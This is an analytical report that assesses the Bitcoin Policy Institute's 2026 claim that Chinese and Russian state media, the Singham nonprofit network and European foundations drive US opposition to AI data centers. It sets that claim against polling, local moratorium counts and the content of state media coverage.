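# The Bitcoin Policy Institute's allegation of foreign influence on opposition to US data centers

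## What the report alleges and who wrote it

In May 2026 the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that promotes Bitcoin, alleged that foreign actors are supporting the American campaign against AI data centers, which house the computers that companies use to train and run AI models. It pointed to Chinese and Russian state media, a network of US nonprofits funded by a businessman in Shanghai, and the foundations of European billionaires. It argued that they all push toward a legal halt to building data centers in the United States.

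Sam Lyman, head of research at the Bitcoin Policy Institute (BPI), made the allegation in *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI*, published on 18 May 2026. Lyman opens with a panel on the dangers of AI that Senator Bernie Sanders held in the Capitol on 29 April. Two of the four panelists were Chinese academics whom Lyman describes as affiliates of the Chinese government, and he calls the event the culmination of an influence campaign. A month earlier, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. A moratorium is a temporary legal halt, here to approving or building data centers. Towns, counties and states can also impose one, and Lyman counts at least 54 local moratoriums already passed.

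### The three "vectors"

Lyman calls his three channels "vectors of foreign influence" and documents them from public sources: the state media's output, US tax filings, foreign foundations' published grant lists, a 2023 *New York Times* investigation, a Delhi police charge sheet and House committee inquiries. "None of this is hidden," he writes. He reports no interviews or leaked documents, and no data of his own on social media accounts. The news site Domino Theory listed the lack of rigorous independent investigation among the report's weaknesses. That criticism seems fair, though anyone can look up the same sources.

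The state media are the Chinese outlets CGTN, *China Daily* and *Global Times*, and Russia's RT. The Chinese outlets have told English-speaking audiences that data centers raise American electricity bills. Lyman points out that the Chinese government covers up to half the energy costs of its own data center operators. "The asymmetry is what gives the operation away," he writes. An influence operation is an organized attempt to shape opinion. It is overt when the sponsor works under its own name and covert when the sponsor hides its identity. Everything Lyman lists from the state media is overt, so readers can easily find out who is behind a *Global Times* article.

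The businessman in Shanghai is Neville Roy Singham, an American who funds a group of nonprofits and media outlets. They include the think tank Tricontinental, the news site Peoples Dispatch and the antiwar group CodePink, which gets part of its budget from him. Lyman describes the network as aligned with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and says it has spent nearly five years producing content against US AI infrastructure, AI labs and export controls on chips. He calls it a 501(c)(3) ecosystem, after the section of the tax code that covers charities. Donors can deduct their gifts to a 501(c)(3), and in exchange the law limits how much it may lobby and bars it from backing candidates.

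In discussing Singham, Lyman comes closest to alleging that a foreign government gives the orders. He argues that public reporting already justifies registration under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires agents of foreign principals to register with the Justice Department, but he notes that prosecutors have charged no entity in the network under that law. The records he relies on here vary in weight, from tax filings that document payments to a police charge sheet that makes accusations and a committee's letter that asks for information. Lyman blurs this distinction in his conclusion, where he writes that payments to a parallel network in India were "judicially identified" as coming from the Chinese government. The document he cites earlier for that claim is the Delhi police charge sheet.

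Lyman's account of the European money focuses on Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss billionaire, and the Oak Foundation of the British billionaire Alan Parker. He writes that foreign-tied charitable vehicles, including theirs, have moved more than $2 billion into US advocacy groups, and that "a significant portion" now goes to organizations fighting data centers, but he does not say how much. Some of the money passes through 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organizations, which can lobby freely, do some campaigning, and don't have to disclose their donors to the public.

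Lyman calls this dark money, which usually means political or advocacy spending whose original donors the public cannot identify. The term is an odd fit for much of what he describes, since he took names and amounts from published grant lists and tax filings. It fits better once a large 501(c)(4) has pooled a gift with other donors' money and distributed it.

BPI's press release made a stronger claim about the money than Lyman did. Lyman attributes the $2 billion to six funding vehicles, but the press release attributed all of it to those of Wyss and Parker (Bitcoin Policy Institute, 2026). Lyman's figures are roughly $700 million for Wyss's vehicles and a little over $750 million for Parker's.

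### What the convergence is supposed to prove

Lyman argues that the three strands belong together because they all favor slowing the American buildout. He also takes the speed of the moratorium bill as a sign of coordination. The bill came 107 days after more than 230 groups, several of which had received money from the foundations he names, sent Congress a letter asking for a moratorium.

Yet he does not claim that the strands work together. Whether they "formally coordinate", he writes, is a question for FARA enforcement, the tax authorities and the intelligence community, but the "convergence on a single policy outcome is already documented". In the next paragraph, however, he refers to "Beijing's intent in this influence campaign", which presupposes that they do coordinate.

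Leaving that question open weakens the argument considerably. Convergence is evidence of a common plan only to the extent that it would be unexpected without one, and here it would mostly be expected. Chinese state media have reason to disparage American infrastructure regardless of what others do. Climate foundations fund climate groups, which tend to dislike large new sources of electricity demand. Marxist organizations oppose big technology companies. Each could easily have come to oppose data centers independently. A coalition of 230 organizations would also be likely to include at least one with a foreign donor.

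Lyman also makes a more modest claim, that people deciding on a data center should be able to see who funds the advocacy groups weighing in. This could be right even if every group acts on its own. He grants that Americans have "legitimate concerns about water use, energy costs, and grid capacity" and that these deserve serious local deliberation, a point BPI repeated in its press release. So the report does not claim outright that foreigners invented the opposition, though people who have since cited it have sometimes overlooked this. By spring 2026, polls showed that the opposition included a large majority of Americans.

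### BPI, its author and their interests

The Bitcoin Policy Institute (BPI) began work in 2021. Its *Who We Are* page describes it as nonpartisan, reports a core staff of ten and nearly 25 fellows and advisers by early 2025, and lists Bitcoin mining and energy among its research areas. In Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR reporter described BPI as primarily an advocate for the crypto industry and found little direct evidence in the report that a campaign existed or was having much effect. AI is a newer subject for BPI. Lyman writes that it has argued for American leadership in computing, including AI, for two years.

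Lyman had been at the institute for about ten weeks when the report came out. The Bitcoin Policy Institute (2026) announced his hiring on 10 March, as part of an expansion of its work on the overlap between Bitcoin and AI. He had previously been senior adviser and chief speechwriter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and, before that, director of public policy at Riot Platforms, a Bitcoin mining company that his BPI biography calls "a digital assets and AI infrastructure company". ProPublica's *Samuel Lyman* page reproduces the financial disclosure from his appointment to the Treasury in April 2025. The disclosure lists $343,000 in salary and bonus from Riot, as well as holdings of Riot shares and Bitcoin, each worth between $15,001 and $50,000. It predates the report by over a year, so he may have sold both before the report came out.

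The "AI infrastructure" in that description matters, because Bitcoin miners have a direct stake in the data center business. Mining means running warehouses of specialized computers around the clock, and the hard part is getting land, cooling and above all a big connection to the electricity grid. AI data centers need the same things. Several mining companies have therefore converted sites to AI work or leased them to AI firms, and a ban on new AI data centers could close off that line of business. (It might also make the sites already running more valuable, so the interest does not point entirely one way.)

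It is hard to tell from outside how much of BPI's money comes from miners. BPI says it takes no direction from Bitcoin companies or other interested parties. Its donation page names no donors, but some gifts have been announced voluntarily, including $25,000 from Hoseki, a Bitcoin company (No BS Bitcoin, *Hoseki Announces $25K Donation to Bitcoin Policy Institute*). On 5 May 2026, thirteen days before the report on foreign influence, the Bitcoin Policy Institute (2026) announced a grant from a foreign funder, the Gibraltar-based Xapo Bank, to educate British policymakers about Bitcoin.

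Impala's nonprofit database entry, *Bitcoin Policy Institute*, lists three more sources of grants for 2024: the Human Rights Foundation and the Vanguard and Fidelity charitable funds. The last two run donor-advised funds, which let a donor give money and later recommend where it should go. The public record of the grant shows the fund's name instead of the donor's. BPI also has a lobbying arm, BPI Action, which is a 501(c)(4). Citation Needed's *Bitcoin Policy Institute* page, part of a crypto-lobbying tracker, labels it dark money. These arrangements are legal and ordinary, and most 501(c)(3) charities do not have to publish their donors' names, but BPI falls short of the transparency it asks of the groups on the other side.

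An interest of this kind is a reason to check the evidence, but it does not refute it. Lyman reports that the Wyss Foundation gave $1,255,000 in 2024 to the charitable arm of a group that later signed the letter to Congress. Readers can check that claim against the foundation's grant list, and it would be just as true or false if Riot had written the report. But an author with an interest can choose which facts to include and how to describe them, so the claims that depend on judgment, such as what a grant was for, need the closest checking. A spokesperson for the Wyss Foundation told Fox News that its grants to the organizations in the report were for "completely unrelated issues", which disputes the meaning of the payments but does not deny that the foundation made them.

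Many of those making claims on both sides have an interest in the dispute, but that alone doesn't discredit what they claim. Greenpeace USA, which Lyman lists among the Wyss-funded signatories, has published its own map of the Bitcoin lobby's connections to corporate and conservative groups. Many of the wealthy people promoting the China theory hold investments in AI, as the NPR story notes. Domino Theory, citing *WIRED*, reports that a nonprofit with links to executives at OpenAI and Palantir has paid influencers to spread pro-AI messages and stoke fears about China.

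### The claim before May 2026

Most of the allegation was circulating before Lyman wrote it down. In March, Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked an industry audience what China would do to keep Americans from building data centers. Domino Theory quotes him as answering that it would use "our system of free press and freedom of information to influence people". Guthrie was arguing from China's motive, which is plain but does not alone show that China acted.

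In April the American Energy Institute, an energy advocacy group, reported that Swiss, British and Danish donors had given over $39 million to a dozen American groups that oppose data centers, a figure Lyman later used. The institute's chief executive, Jason Isaac, told The Center Square that the opposition "is not organic or purely local". In August the blogger Andy Masley reviewed the institute's document in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* and found no claim that Chinese money was involved. He adds that the $39 million is mostly general giving to climate and progressive groups, much of it over ten years or longer. Masley doubts the foreign explanation even though he thinks the backlash against data centers is misguided.

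News coverage introduced the connection to China. The Center Square reported the findings alongside warnings about "communist China" from Michael Lucci, who heads a group called State Armor. Masley points out that the Washington Free Beacon put *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show*, which is about European donors, in its China category. A Washington Examiner opinion piece of 16 April, *Foreign cash is sabotaging America in AI race against China* (2026), also paired foreign money with China in its headline. The Free Beacon surveyed data center stories in Chinese, Russian and Iranian media that month, and Lyman drew on the same Chinese articles.

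By 5 May the idea was common enough for Semafor to cover it in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026), which reported that experts found it far-fetched that China was meaningfully driving the pushback. Samm Sacks, who studies technology in US-China relations, told Semafor that Chinese state media tend to "take advantage of narratives that are already underway in the US". The claim had also reached local politics. On the same day, Cowboy State Daily's *Foreign dark money claims collide with anger over Wyoming data centers* (2026) included a speaker's comparison with the fights over fracking. The speaker said that opposition to fracking began with legitimate questions and that foreign adversaries had poured money into it.

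Lyman's contribution was mainly to group the state media and the European foundations with the Singham network, which the *New York Times* had investigated in 2023, and to link them all to the moratorium bill. Fox News had the report first and opened its story with a CodePink video opposing a planned data center in Utah. CodePink had posted the video the day before, and it had 356 likes by early Monday afternoon. Fox wrote that, according to the report, the video was no coincidence.

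### Link, direction and effect

CodePink's tie to Singham's money is well documented. That tie doesn't establish whether anyone in Beijing asked for the video, or whether the video changed anyone's mind in Utah. Arguments about foreign influence tend to combine these questions, which are better considered separately.

A foreign link is a tie of money, staff, content or nationality between an activity and someone abroad. Foreign direction means that a foreign government controls or instructs the activity, which a link alone does not show. An effect is a difference the activity made to opinion, law or a project, compared with what would have happened without it. Links are the easiest to find because they appear in tax filings and bylines. Proving direction usually requires inside evidence, such as instructions or payments from an official body. Proving an effect is harder still, because nobody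 can know for certain how a council would have voted without one of the participants.

Suppose a town council in Ohio is about to vote on a data center. A river charity that once took $20,000 from a Danish family foundation to count fish now hires a lawyer. The lawyer finds a flaw in the water permit, and the council rejects the project. Meanwhile, a foreign intelligence service runs forty fake accounts that pose as townspeople, and their posts draw eleven views. The charity has a foreign link and affected the outcome, but no foreign government directed it. It is less clear whether the Danish money had an effect, because the charity might have found a lawyer anyway. The fake accounts were directed by a foreign government but had little or no effect. A newspaper could truthfully report that foreign-linked groups fought the data center and that the council rejected it, and most readers would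 conclude that a foreign power had stopped it.

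## How large the opposition is and when it arose

The best way to estimate what Americans would have done about data centers without foreign influence is to look at the record of what they were already doing and when.

### The first fights

Residents were stopping data centers in Oregon and Virginia by 2023. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, includes their disputes in *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, a study of local opposition up to March 2025. In November 2022, neighbors in Alexandria, Virginia, got the county planning commission to defer a $165 million project indefinitely. In June 2023, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million data center, and the new board canceled it a month later. The town of Peculiar, Missouri, struck data centers from its zoning code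 in October 2024 after a campaign by the group Don't Dump Data in Peculiar. The next month, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, unseated every council member who had backed an Amazon project.

Virginia had the most opposition because it had the most data center construction. Environmental groups and homeowner associations there formed the Data Center Reform Coalition in 2023. In *Washington Post* polls, support for data centers in the state fell from 69% that year to 35% in April 2026.

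By March 2025, Data Center Watch had counted 142 opposition groups in 24 states. That was nine months before the coalition wrote to Congress asking for a national moratorium, and more than a year before BPI published its first report.

### When opinion turned

National polling came later than the local fights. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports its first poll on the subject, conducted from 2 to 18 March 2026. Gallup used the wording of its long-running question about nuclear plants, asking whether people favored or opposed building AI data centers in their area. The sample was 1,000 adults, according to AI Nexus Daily's *Americans do not want AI data centers in their backyards* (2026). Gallup found that 71% were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never gone above 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

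Majorities of every party were opposed, but Democrats were the most likely to be strongly opposed, at 56%, compared with 48% of independents and 39% of Republicans.

Gallup's single poll cannot show a trend, but three other pollsters have repeated their questions. The news site Heatmap has run four polls with an identically worded question about a data center near the respondent's home, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* has the longest series. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* compares two surveys from 2026.

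Several other polls are useful mainly as a warning about question wording. They include a June survey by the consultancy Milltown Partners, covered in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), and an August survey by the consultancy Public First, covered in Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026). The most recent are YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community*, from late August, and Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, from 23 November.

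| Pollster | People surveyed | Opposed to a local data center |
|---|---|---|
| Change Research | Registered voters (2,702 in April 2026) | 26% in March 2025, 52% in December 2025, 65% in April 2026 |
| Heatmap | Registered voters (2,045 in August 2026) | 42% in August 2025, 51% in February 2026, 71% in May, 75% in August |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Adult citizens (1,320 in the second survey) | 49% in February and March 2026, 61% in June and July |
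| Gallup | 1,000 adults | 71% in March 2026 |
| Milltown Partners | Not given by Axios | 34% in June 2026 |
| Public First | 2,007 adults | 46% in August 2026 |
| YouGov | US adults | Nearly two-thirds in late August 2026 |
| Rasmussen Reports | Voters | 57% in November 2026 |

Only numbers within the same row can safely be compared. Heatmap and Public First polled in the same week of August, but their results differ by 29 points. Public First listed a data center among ten things that might be built nearby, including housing, roads and a solar farm, and 28% of its respondents took neither side. The Annenberg survey offered "neither" as an explicit option, and a quarter of respondents chose it. Hardly anyone took a middle position on Gallup's question. So the 57% in November does not mean that opposition has fallen since the summer.

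Support for data centers varies with the question asked, even within a single poll, and with the data center's stated purpose. Milltown's respondents were slightly more likely to support a data center near home than to oppose one (38% to 34%), but 49% of them supported a moratorium on new construction and only 16% opposed it. ITIF, the technology think tank that commissioned the Public First survey, reports majority support for data centers that serve online banking or video streaming, and less support for ones that train AI models.

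Even so, opposition rose steeply in all three repeated series. In Change Research's polls, local support fell from 51% to 36% between March and December 2025, and by the end of the year more than half of voters were opposed. Many of them probably didn't hold the view firmly yet. Aton (2025) reported in *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds* that most people were barely paying attention in December 2025. In September 2026, the Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) found that many people were still unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them.

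### What "blocked or delayed" includes

The $64 billion in Data Center Watch's first study is the sum of $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones. A project is "blocked" if local authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition. It is "delayed" if its timetable has slipped but the developer is still seeking approval.

One project accounts for $14 billion of the $18 billion in blocked projects. The developer Tract withdrew it from the Phoenix suburbs of Goodyear and Buckeye in May 2024, then announced a similar one nearby three months later. Data Center Watch treats the second as a separate project, so the first still counts as blocked. A single development, the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, makes up more than half of the delayed total. Opponents were fighting it in court. Another project counted as delayed,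 in Powhatan County, Virginia, already had its approval.

Later totals are larger:

- Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* put the second quarter of 2025 at $98 billion, more than all the earlier quarters since 2023 combined.
- For 2025 as a whole, Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives at least $156 billion in one place and $152 billion in another.
- Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026.
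- The second quarter of 2026 was lower, at 45 projects and $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*.

These figures are the announced values of projects that ran into trouble, and do not measure how much investment opponents have driven out of the country. Data Center Watch warns that blaming opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape", because grid connections, permits and market conditions also delay projects. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 ran late.

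Cancellations are a stricter measure. Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) cites Heatmap's count of projects that developers cancelled because of local opposition: two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported more than 20 further cancellations in the first quarter of 2026. Opponents often lose, too. Fortune reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began weeks later.

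The number of opposition groups has grown even faster than the number of cancellations. It rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 a few months later, according to Data Center Watch figures cited by Fortune (2026). It then almost stopped growing, reaching 843 in the second quarter.

### Moratoriums in both parties' territory

Lyman's count of at least 54 local moratoriums was probably out of date when he published it. Power the Future, an energy advocacy group, uses the same "54+" in a chart alongside totals for groups and projects that Data Center Watch published in mid-2025. Six weeks after Lyman's report, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) gave a figure more than five times as high. That figure covers temporary and permanent bans since 2023, but the vast majority of them date from 2026.

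By August, Heatmap had counted more than 530 counties and municipalities that had restricted or banned data centers. The latest national figure, from ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) in October, is slightly lower because it counts only places with a moratorium or a ban and seems to leave out milder restrictions. Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that most states have at least one city or county that has moved to pause construction.

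State governments have been more hesitant. Data Center Watch described Maine as one House vote away from the country's first statewide ban, but the governor vetoed the freeze. New York's legislature passed a data center bill in June 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, did not sign it, but on 14 July she ordered a pause of up to a year in state environmental permits. Republican-run Texas has also paused permits for large data centers.

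The opposition has always been bipartisan, although the national bill came from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. In its first study, Data Center Watch reviewed statements by elected officials in districts with large proposed projects and found that 55% of those who had publicly opposed one were Republicans. This is partly because most large projects are in Republican states. In early 2026, legislators from both parties introduced statewide moratorium bills in a total of 14 states.

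Few moratoriums have delayed a data center. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed the moratoriums project by project and concluded that three projects, with about 2.3 gigawatts of capacity between them, would probably be late. Developers plan about 21 gigawatts in the areas with moratoriums, and SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts to open nationwide in 2027. The analysis leaves out the Texas pause. Many moratoriums don't cover a project's site or take effect after it has its permit. Others may have no project to stop, because governments increasingly act before anyone has proposed one, as Data Center Watch (2026) observed in *Briefing 09/24/2026*.

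### What residents object to

In April 2026, Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the resources that data centers consume, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% brought up pollution, including noise. About one in five worried about traffic, crowding or the loss of land, and a similar share worried about higher bills and other costs. Most of the rest had concerns about AI itself. Water comes up more often in disputes over particular projects. Gizmodo reported that opponents raised it in more than 40% of contested projects, ahead of energy use and electricity prices.

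People are especially sensitive to higher energy bills. In a poll covered by E&E News, support for a local data center halved if it would add $10 to the monthly bill.

Residents also complain about not knowing who they are dealing with. The $12 billion proposal in Culpeper County, Virginia, came from a company called Culpeper Acquisitions, and there were only reports that Google or Meta might eventually use the site. In Cascade Locks, the developer's credibility was an issue in the recall.

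Americans could learn about these concerns from American sources. In an early 2025 Change Research survey, most voters said they had heard little or nothing about data centers being built locally. Nearly a third of the substantive comments in that survey were about energy demand, and several people named projects near them, such as Elon Musk's supercomputer in Memphis. By August, about two-thirds of voters had heard at least "some" about data centers. In September 2025 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, published an analysis of 130 power line projects that served only to connect data centers. The projects cost about $4.3 billion, and utilities were recovering more than 95% of that from all their customers. Chinese state media have stressed the same worry about bills.

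Some of the American coverage uses weak evidence to exaggerate the harm data centers do, and such exaggerations can spread without foreign help. NationofChange quotes a man in Oneonta, New York, whose electricity bill rose from $250 in October 2025 to $529 in July 2026, as an example of what data centers do to bills. But that compares autumn with midsummer, when many households run air conditioning, and it does not separate data centers from other causes of higher rates. Gizmodo cites a finding that people within a mile of certain data centers breathe dirtier air than the national average, but that could be because many data centers are near cities and highways.

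### The argument from timing

Change Research surveyed voters from December 5 to 10, 2025, and found that 52% opposed local data centers. The coalition letter went to Congress on December 8, while the survey was underway, so it can hardly have persuaded them. Lyman's account also includes events from after the survey, such as Sanders's April 2026 panel with the Chinese academics and the video about the Utah project that CodePink posted in May.

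The dates are less useful for judging the rest of the allegation. Lyman attributes nearly five years of hostile content to the Singham network, and that content began well before opinion turned, though not all of it is about data centers. European foundations were also funding American climate groups well before most people had heard of a data center. Early money could in principle have helped the opposition get started, so it is necessary to look at what the grants paid for.

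Foreign media could still have added later to a movement they didn't start. In Heatmap's polls, opposition rose by 20 points between February and May 2026, when Lyman believes the campaign was reaching its peak. Many people's views are also secondhand, which leaves room for persuasion, whether foreign or domestic. Only 8% of the opponents in Milltown's poll knew of a data center near their home, while Fortune (2026) cites a Pew estimate that 38% of Americans live within five miles of one.

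Between the two Annenberg surveys, local opposition rose by 12 points, but people's expectations of AI's effect on the country and their views on regulating it stayed the same. A campaign to turn Americans against AI in general would probably have changed those views too. A campaign only about electricity bills might not have, but neither would the bills themselves, so the surveys can't distinguish between those two causes.

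Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) calls the backlash "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment". That could reflect either targeting by Beijing or Americans' reaction to an unusually large building boom. Data Center Watch now finds similar campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa.

National majorities are also weak evidence about any single decision. Powhatan County approved its $3 billion data center by three votes to two in October 2024, so one changed vote would have reversed the result.

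## Chinese and Russian state media coverage

Foreign governments control CGTN, *China Daily*, the *Global Times* and RT, so these outlets are the obvious place to look for any foreign media contribution to the opposition. Their coverage is clearly linked to foreign governments and, in a broad sense, directed by them. But an official need not have ordered each article, because editors at a state newspaper know what their employer likes and can choose most stories without instructions.

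People dispute whether these outlets ran a campaign against American data centers, as the Bitcoin Policy Institute alleges, or covered them as they cover any bad news about the United States. In a campaign, the outlets would probably give data centers more space than other American problems of similar importance. They might also increase their coverage before a vote, report stories before the American press does, or make claims that are new to Americans, including false ones. A campaign can instead repeat real grievances, which is a well-known technique, but its effect is then much harder to show. The coverage also has to reach Americans to affect their opinions.

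### The items Lyman cites

The oldest item is a CGTN video from October 2025, which the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers* quotes. A narrator, apparently AI-generated, calls data centers "a major devourer of energy" and blames them for a "major spike in energy prices" on the West Coast, in the Mid-Atlantic and in New England. The narrator also blames America's older grid and the cost of rebuilding it, but Lyman omits this part of the video.

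American outlets had already reported the same thing. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that data centers had added at least $15 a month to a typical household's electricity bill in Ohio that summer. On 5 September, PBS News Hour's *How AI is driving a sharp rise in electricity bills* (2025) gave a national audience the same explanation. By the end of October, PBS News Hour's *How data center power demand could lower electricity prices* (2025) had called that explanation "conventional wisdom" and reported on an analysis that disputed it. CGTN returned to the subject in late November, when Mphuthing's *AI data center boom drives U.S. electricity costs higher* (2025) told viewers that ordinary Americans were bearing the expense.

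The *China Daily* article, from 12 March 2026, is the work of a reporter in New York. Lin (2026), in *AI boom sends electricity bills in US skyrocketing*, begins with a brewery in Saratoga Springs whose electricity bill had doubled in a month, a story that a local television station had covered. The rest comes almost entirely from American institutions:

- Federal statistics showed electricity prices up 6.3% in a year, against 2.4% for prices overall.
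- Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that data centers would use between 6.7% and 12% of US electricity by 2028, up from about 4.4% in 2023.
- PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and the District of Columbia, said that demand from data centers "continues to far outstrip new supply".

Lin also cites Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School, whom PBS had interviewed about the same problem six months earlier.

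An American business reporter could have written this article. The brewery's bill is poor evidence about data centers because, as Lin notes, a cold winter had also raised heating demand and tightened the gas market. Saratoga Springs is also outside PJM's territory. American coverage has used household bills just as carelessly, and Lin does not call for a moratorium.

Lyman writes that the *Global Times* "followed with similar coverage" in April, describing a "difficult birth" for American data centers and blaming US trade policy and dependence on Chinese electrical equipment. This closely matches a 2 April editorial in *Huanqiu*, the paper's Chinese-language edition, summarized in Chinascope's *Huanqiu Editorial*. If this is the piece he means, it isn't very similar to the other two. The editors argued that the United States is short of transformers, switchgear and batteries, that China makes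 them, and that tariffs are getting in the way. They did not warn households about their bills, and following their advice would speed up the construction of American data centers.

The *Huanqiu* editorial was based on an American article from the day before. Bloomberg had reported that nearly half of the data centers planned for 2026 were likely to face delay or cancellation, and Semafor and *Huanqiu* both repeated the figure. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) disputes the figure and traces its spread from Bloomberg to TechRadar, Tom's Hardware and The Register, which ran sharper versions of the claim within days.

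Lyman mentions RT in one sentence, accusing it of promoting campaigns for bans in four states, including Maine and Oklahoma. The passage quoted by the Washington Free Beacon is milder. RT's writer says data centers "are increasingly leading to conflicts with local residents" and attributes the worries about grids and prices to those residents. This reads more as a report on the campaigns than a promotion of them. Such campaigns were also ordinary news at the time. In early April, Axios' *These states don't want data centers in their backyards* (2026) reported proposals to restrict or ban data centers in at least 11 states and predicted that Maine would be the first to ban construction.

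More than half of American voters opposed a local data center by early December 2025. Of the items critical of data centers that Lyman cites, only the CGTN video is known to have come out before then.

### The argument from asymmetry

Lyman relies more on the contrast between the articles and China's subsidies for its own data centers than on the articles' content. He also points out that the *Global Times* warned about American power consumption and then, on 26 April, praised a "week of breakthroughs" in Chinese technology. He infers that the Chinese government doesn't believe its own warnings and publishes them to slow the United States down.

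Early in the report, Lyman writes that the subsidy covers "up to half" of operators' energy costs, but in the conclusion he writes that the state is halving the bills of large AI data centers. The first is a maximum, so many operators could be getting much less, while the second implies that large ones generally get the full amount. The Washington Free Beacon also uses "up to half", the more cautious version. Neither Lyman nor the Free Beacon explains which companies qualify or which level of government pays, so the figure can't be used to work out how much a typical Chinese data center saves.

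The argument can hold even if the subsidy is smaller, however, because China is clearly enthusiastic about data centers. CBS News reported in *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* (2026) that Chinese AI firms face little of the opposition that American ones do. Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, toured a new computing center in Zhengzhou for the *Global Times* and called electricity "Washington's shortest stave", meaning the weak point that limits everything else.

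State newspapers that praise their own country and criticize its rival will produce this asymmetry on almost any subject, whether or not there is a plan to stop construction, so insincere coverage doesn't establish that there is a campaign. An editor can also consistently believe that data centers strain the American grid and that China has power to spare. Fortune made the same comparison in August 2025, when it described weak American grids and cited David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity, for the view that power is not a concern in China.

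On 30 April, China Daily's *China powers global artificial intelligence expansion with reliable supply chains* (2026) presented China as a stable supplier of equipment for data centers around the world, a sales pitch that depends on people building them. In November, after the midterm elections, a *Global Times* editorial took up an online joke that American companies should put their data centers in China. The editorial, People's Daily Online's *'US data, computing in China' is more than just a tongue-in-cheek phrase* (2026), estimates that a 100-megawatt project takes about 12 months in China and more than three years in the United States. It puts the cost per megawatt at roughly $5.5 million to $6.5 million in China and $8 million to $12 million in the United States. The editors expected more American restrictions after the election and saw them as another reason to cooperate with China.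 They admitted that moving American data centers to China was "far from reality" and blamed Washington's export controls.

This coverage would benefit Beijing even if no American town rejected a data center, because it promotes Chinese exports and makes the case against chip controls. Beijing could still want both to sell transformers and to see the United States fall behind. The November editorial came out after months of accusations, which may have made the editors more careful, but the April articles predate Lyman's report and are no more hostile than the editorial.

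Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, reads the coverage similarly. He told Michigan Public that "China tends to care a lot more about what you think about China" than about what Americans think of their own neighborhoods. He could not rule out that China was secretly paying influencers to oppose data centers, but he saw no need for it because so many real people already opposed them. In Wired's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*, experts thought any foreign interference was probably just adding to existing tensions. Graham Webster of Stanford told the magazine that BPI's examples don't resemble documented Chinese influence campaigns, as Masley notes in his review of the evidence.

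The Chinese press quickly used the *Wired* article. In late June, Gong and Hu (2026) cited it in *Americans' Opposition to Data Centers Has Nothing to Do with China*, published in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, and said that none of the accusers had provided any evidence. That is an overstatement, since Lyman had at least cited real articles. A Chinese state newspaper would issue this denial whether or not there was a campaign, so the denial isn't evidence for or against one.

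### Alethea's 700 mentions

Linvill and Webster spoke in June, before anyone had published a count of how often state media mentioned data centers. Alethea, a company that monitors online threats for corporate clients, released one on 9 July, and the *New York Times* covered it the same day. The updated version, *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), reports roughly 700 mentions in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June 2026.

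Alethea puts this at about four mentions a day across all the outlets it monitored, or a little more than one a day for each of the three countries. That is a low volume for a campaign. According to Masley, the *Times* described the mentions as a small fraction of each country's coverage of AI. A comparison with coverage of other American troubles, such as immigration or the cost of housing, would be more telling, but Alethea doesn't make one. Its count also starts in January 2026 and has no monthly breakdown, so it can't show whether coverage rose before a vote or followed the American news.

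Coverage that mentions data centers doesn't necessarily attack them. Alethea's summary counts 700 outlets "pushing anti-data-center narratives". *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms* (Roth, 2026) describes the same figure, as reported by the *Times*, as mentions of data centers, only some of which targeted American audiences. Alethea also found about 46 Chinese articles that contrast China's success with America's failure. Its examples include headlines about China's "smart economy" and its reliable supply of AI equipment, which seem unlikely to provoke local opposition to data centers in the US. Chinese-language sites such as Sina and Sohu presented a similar story of American failure to readers in China.

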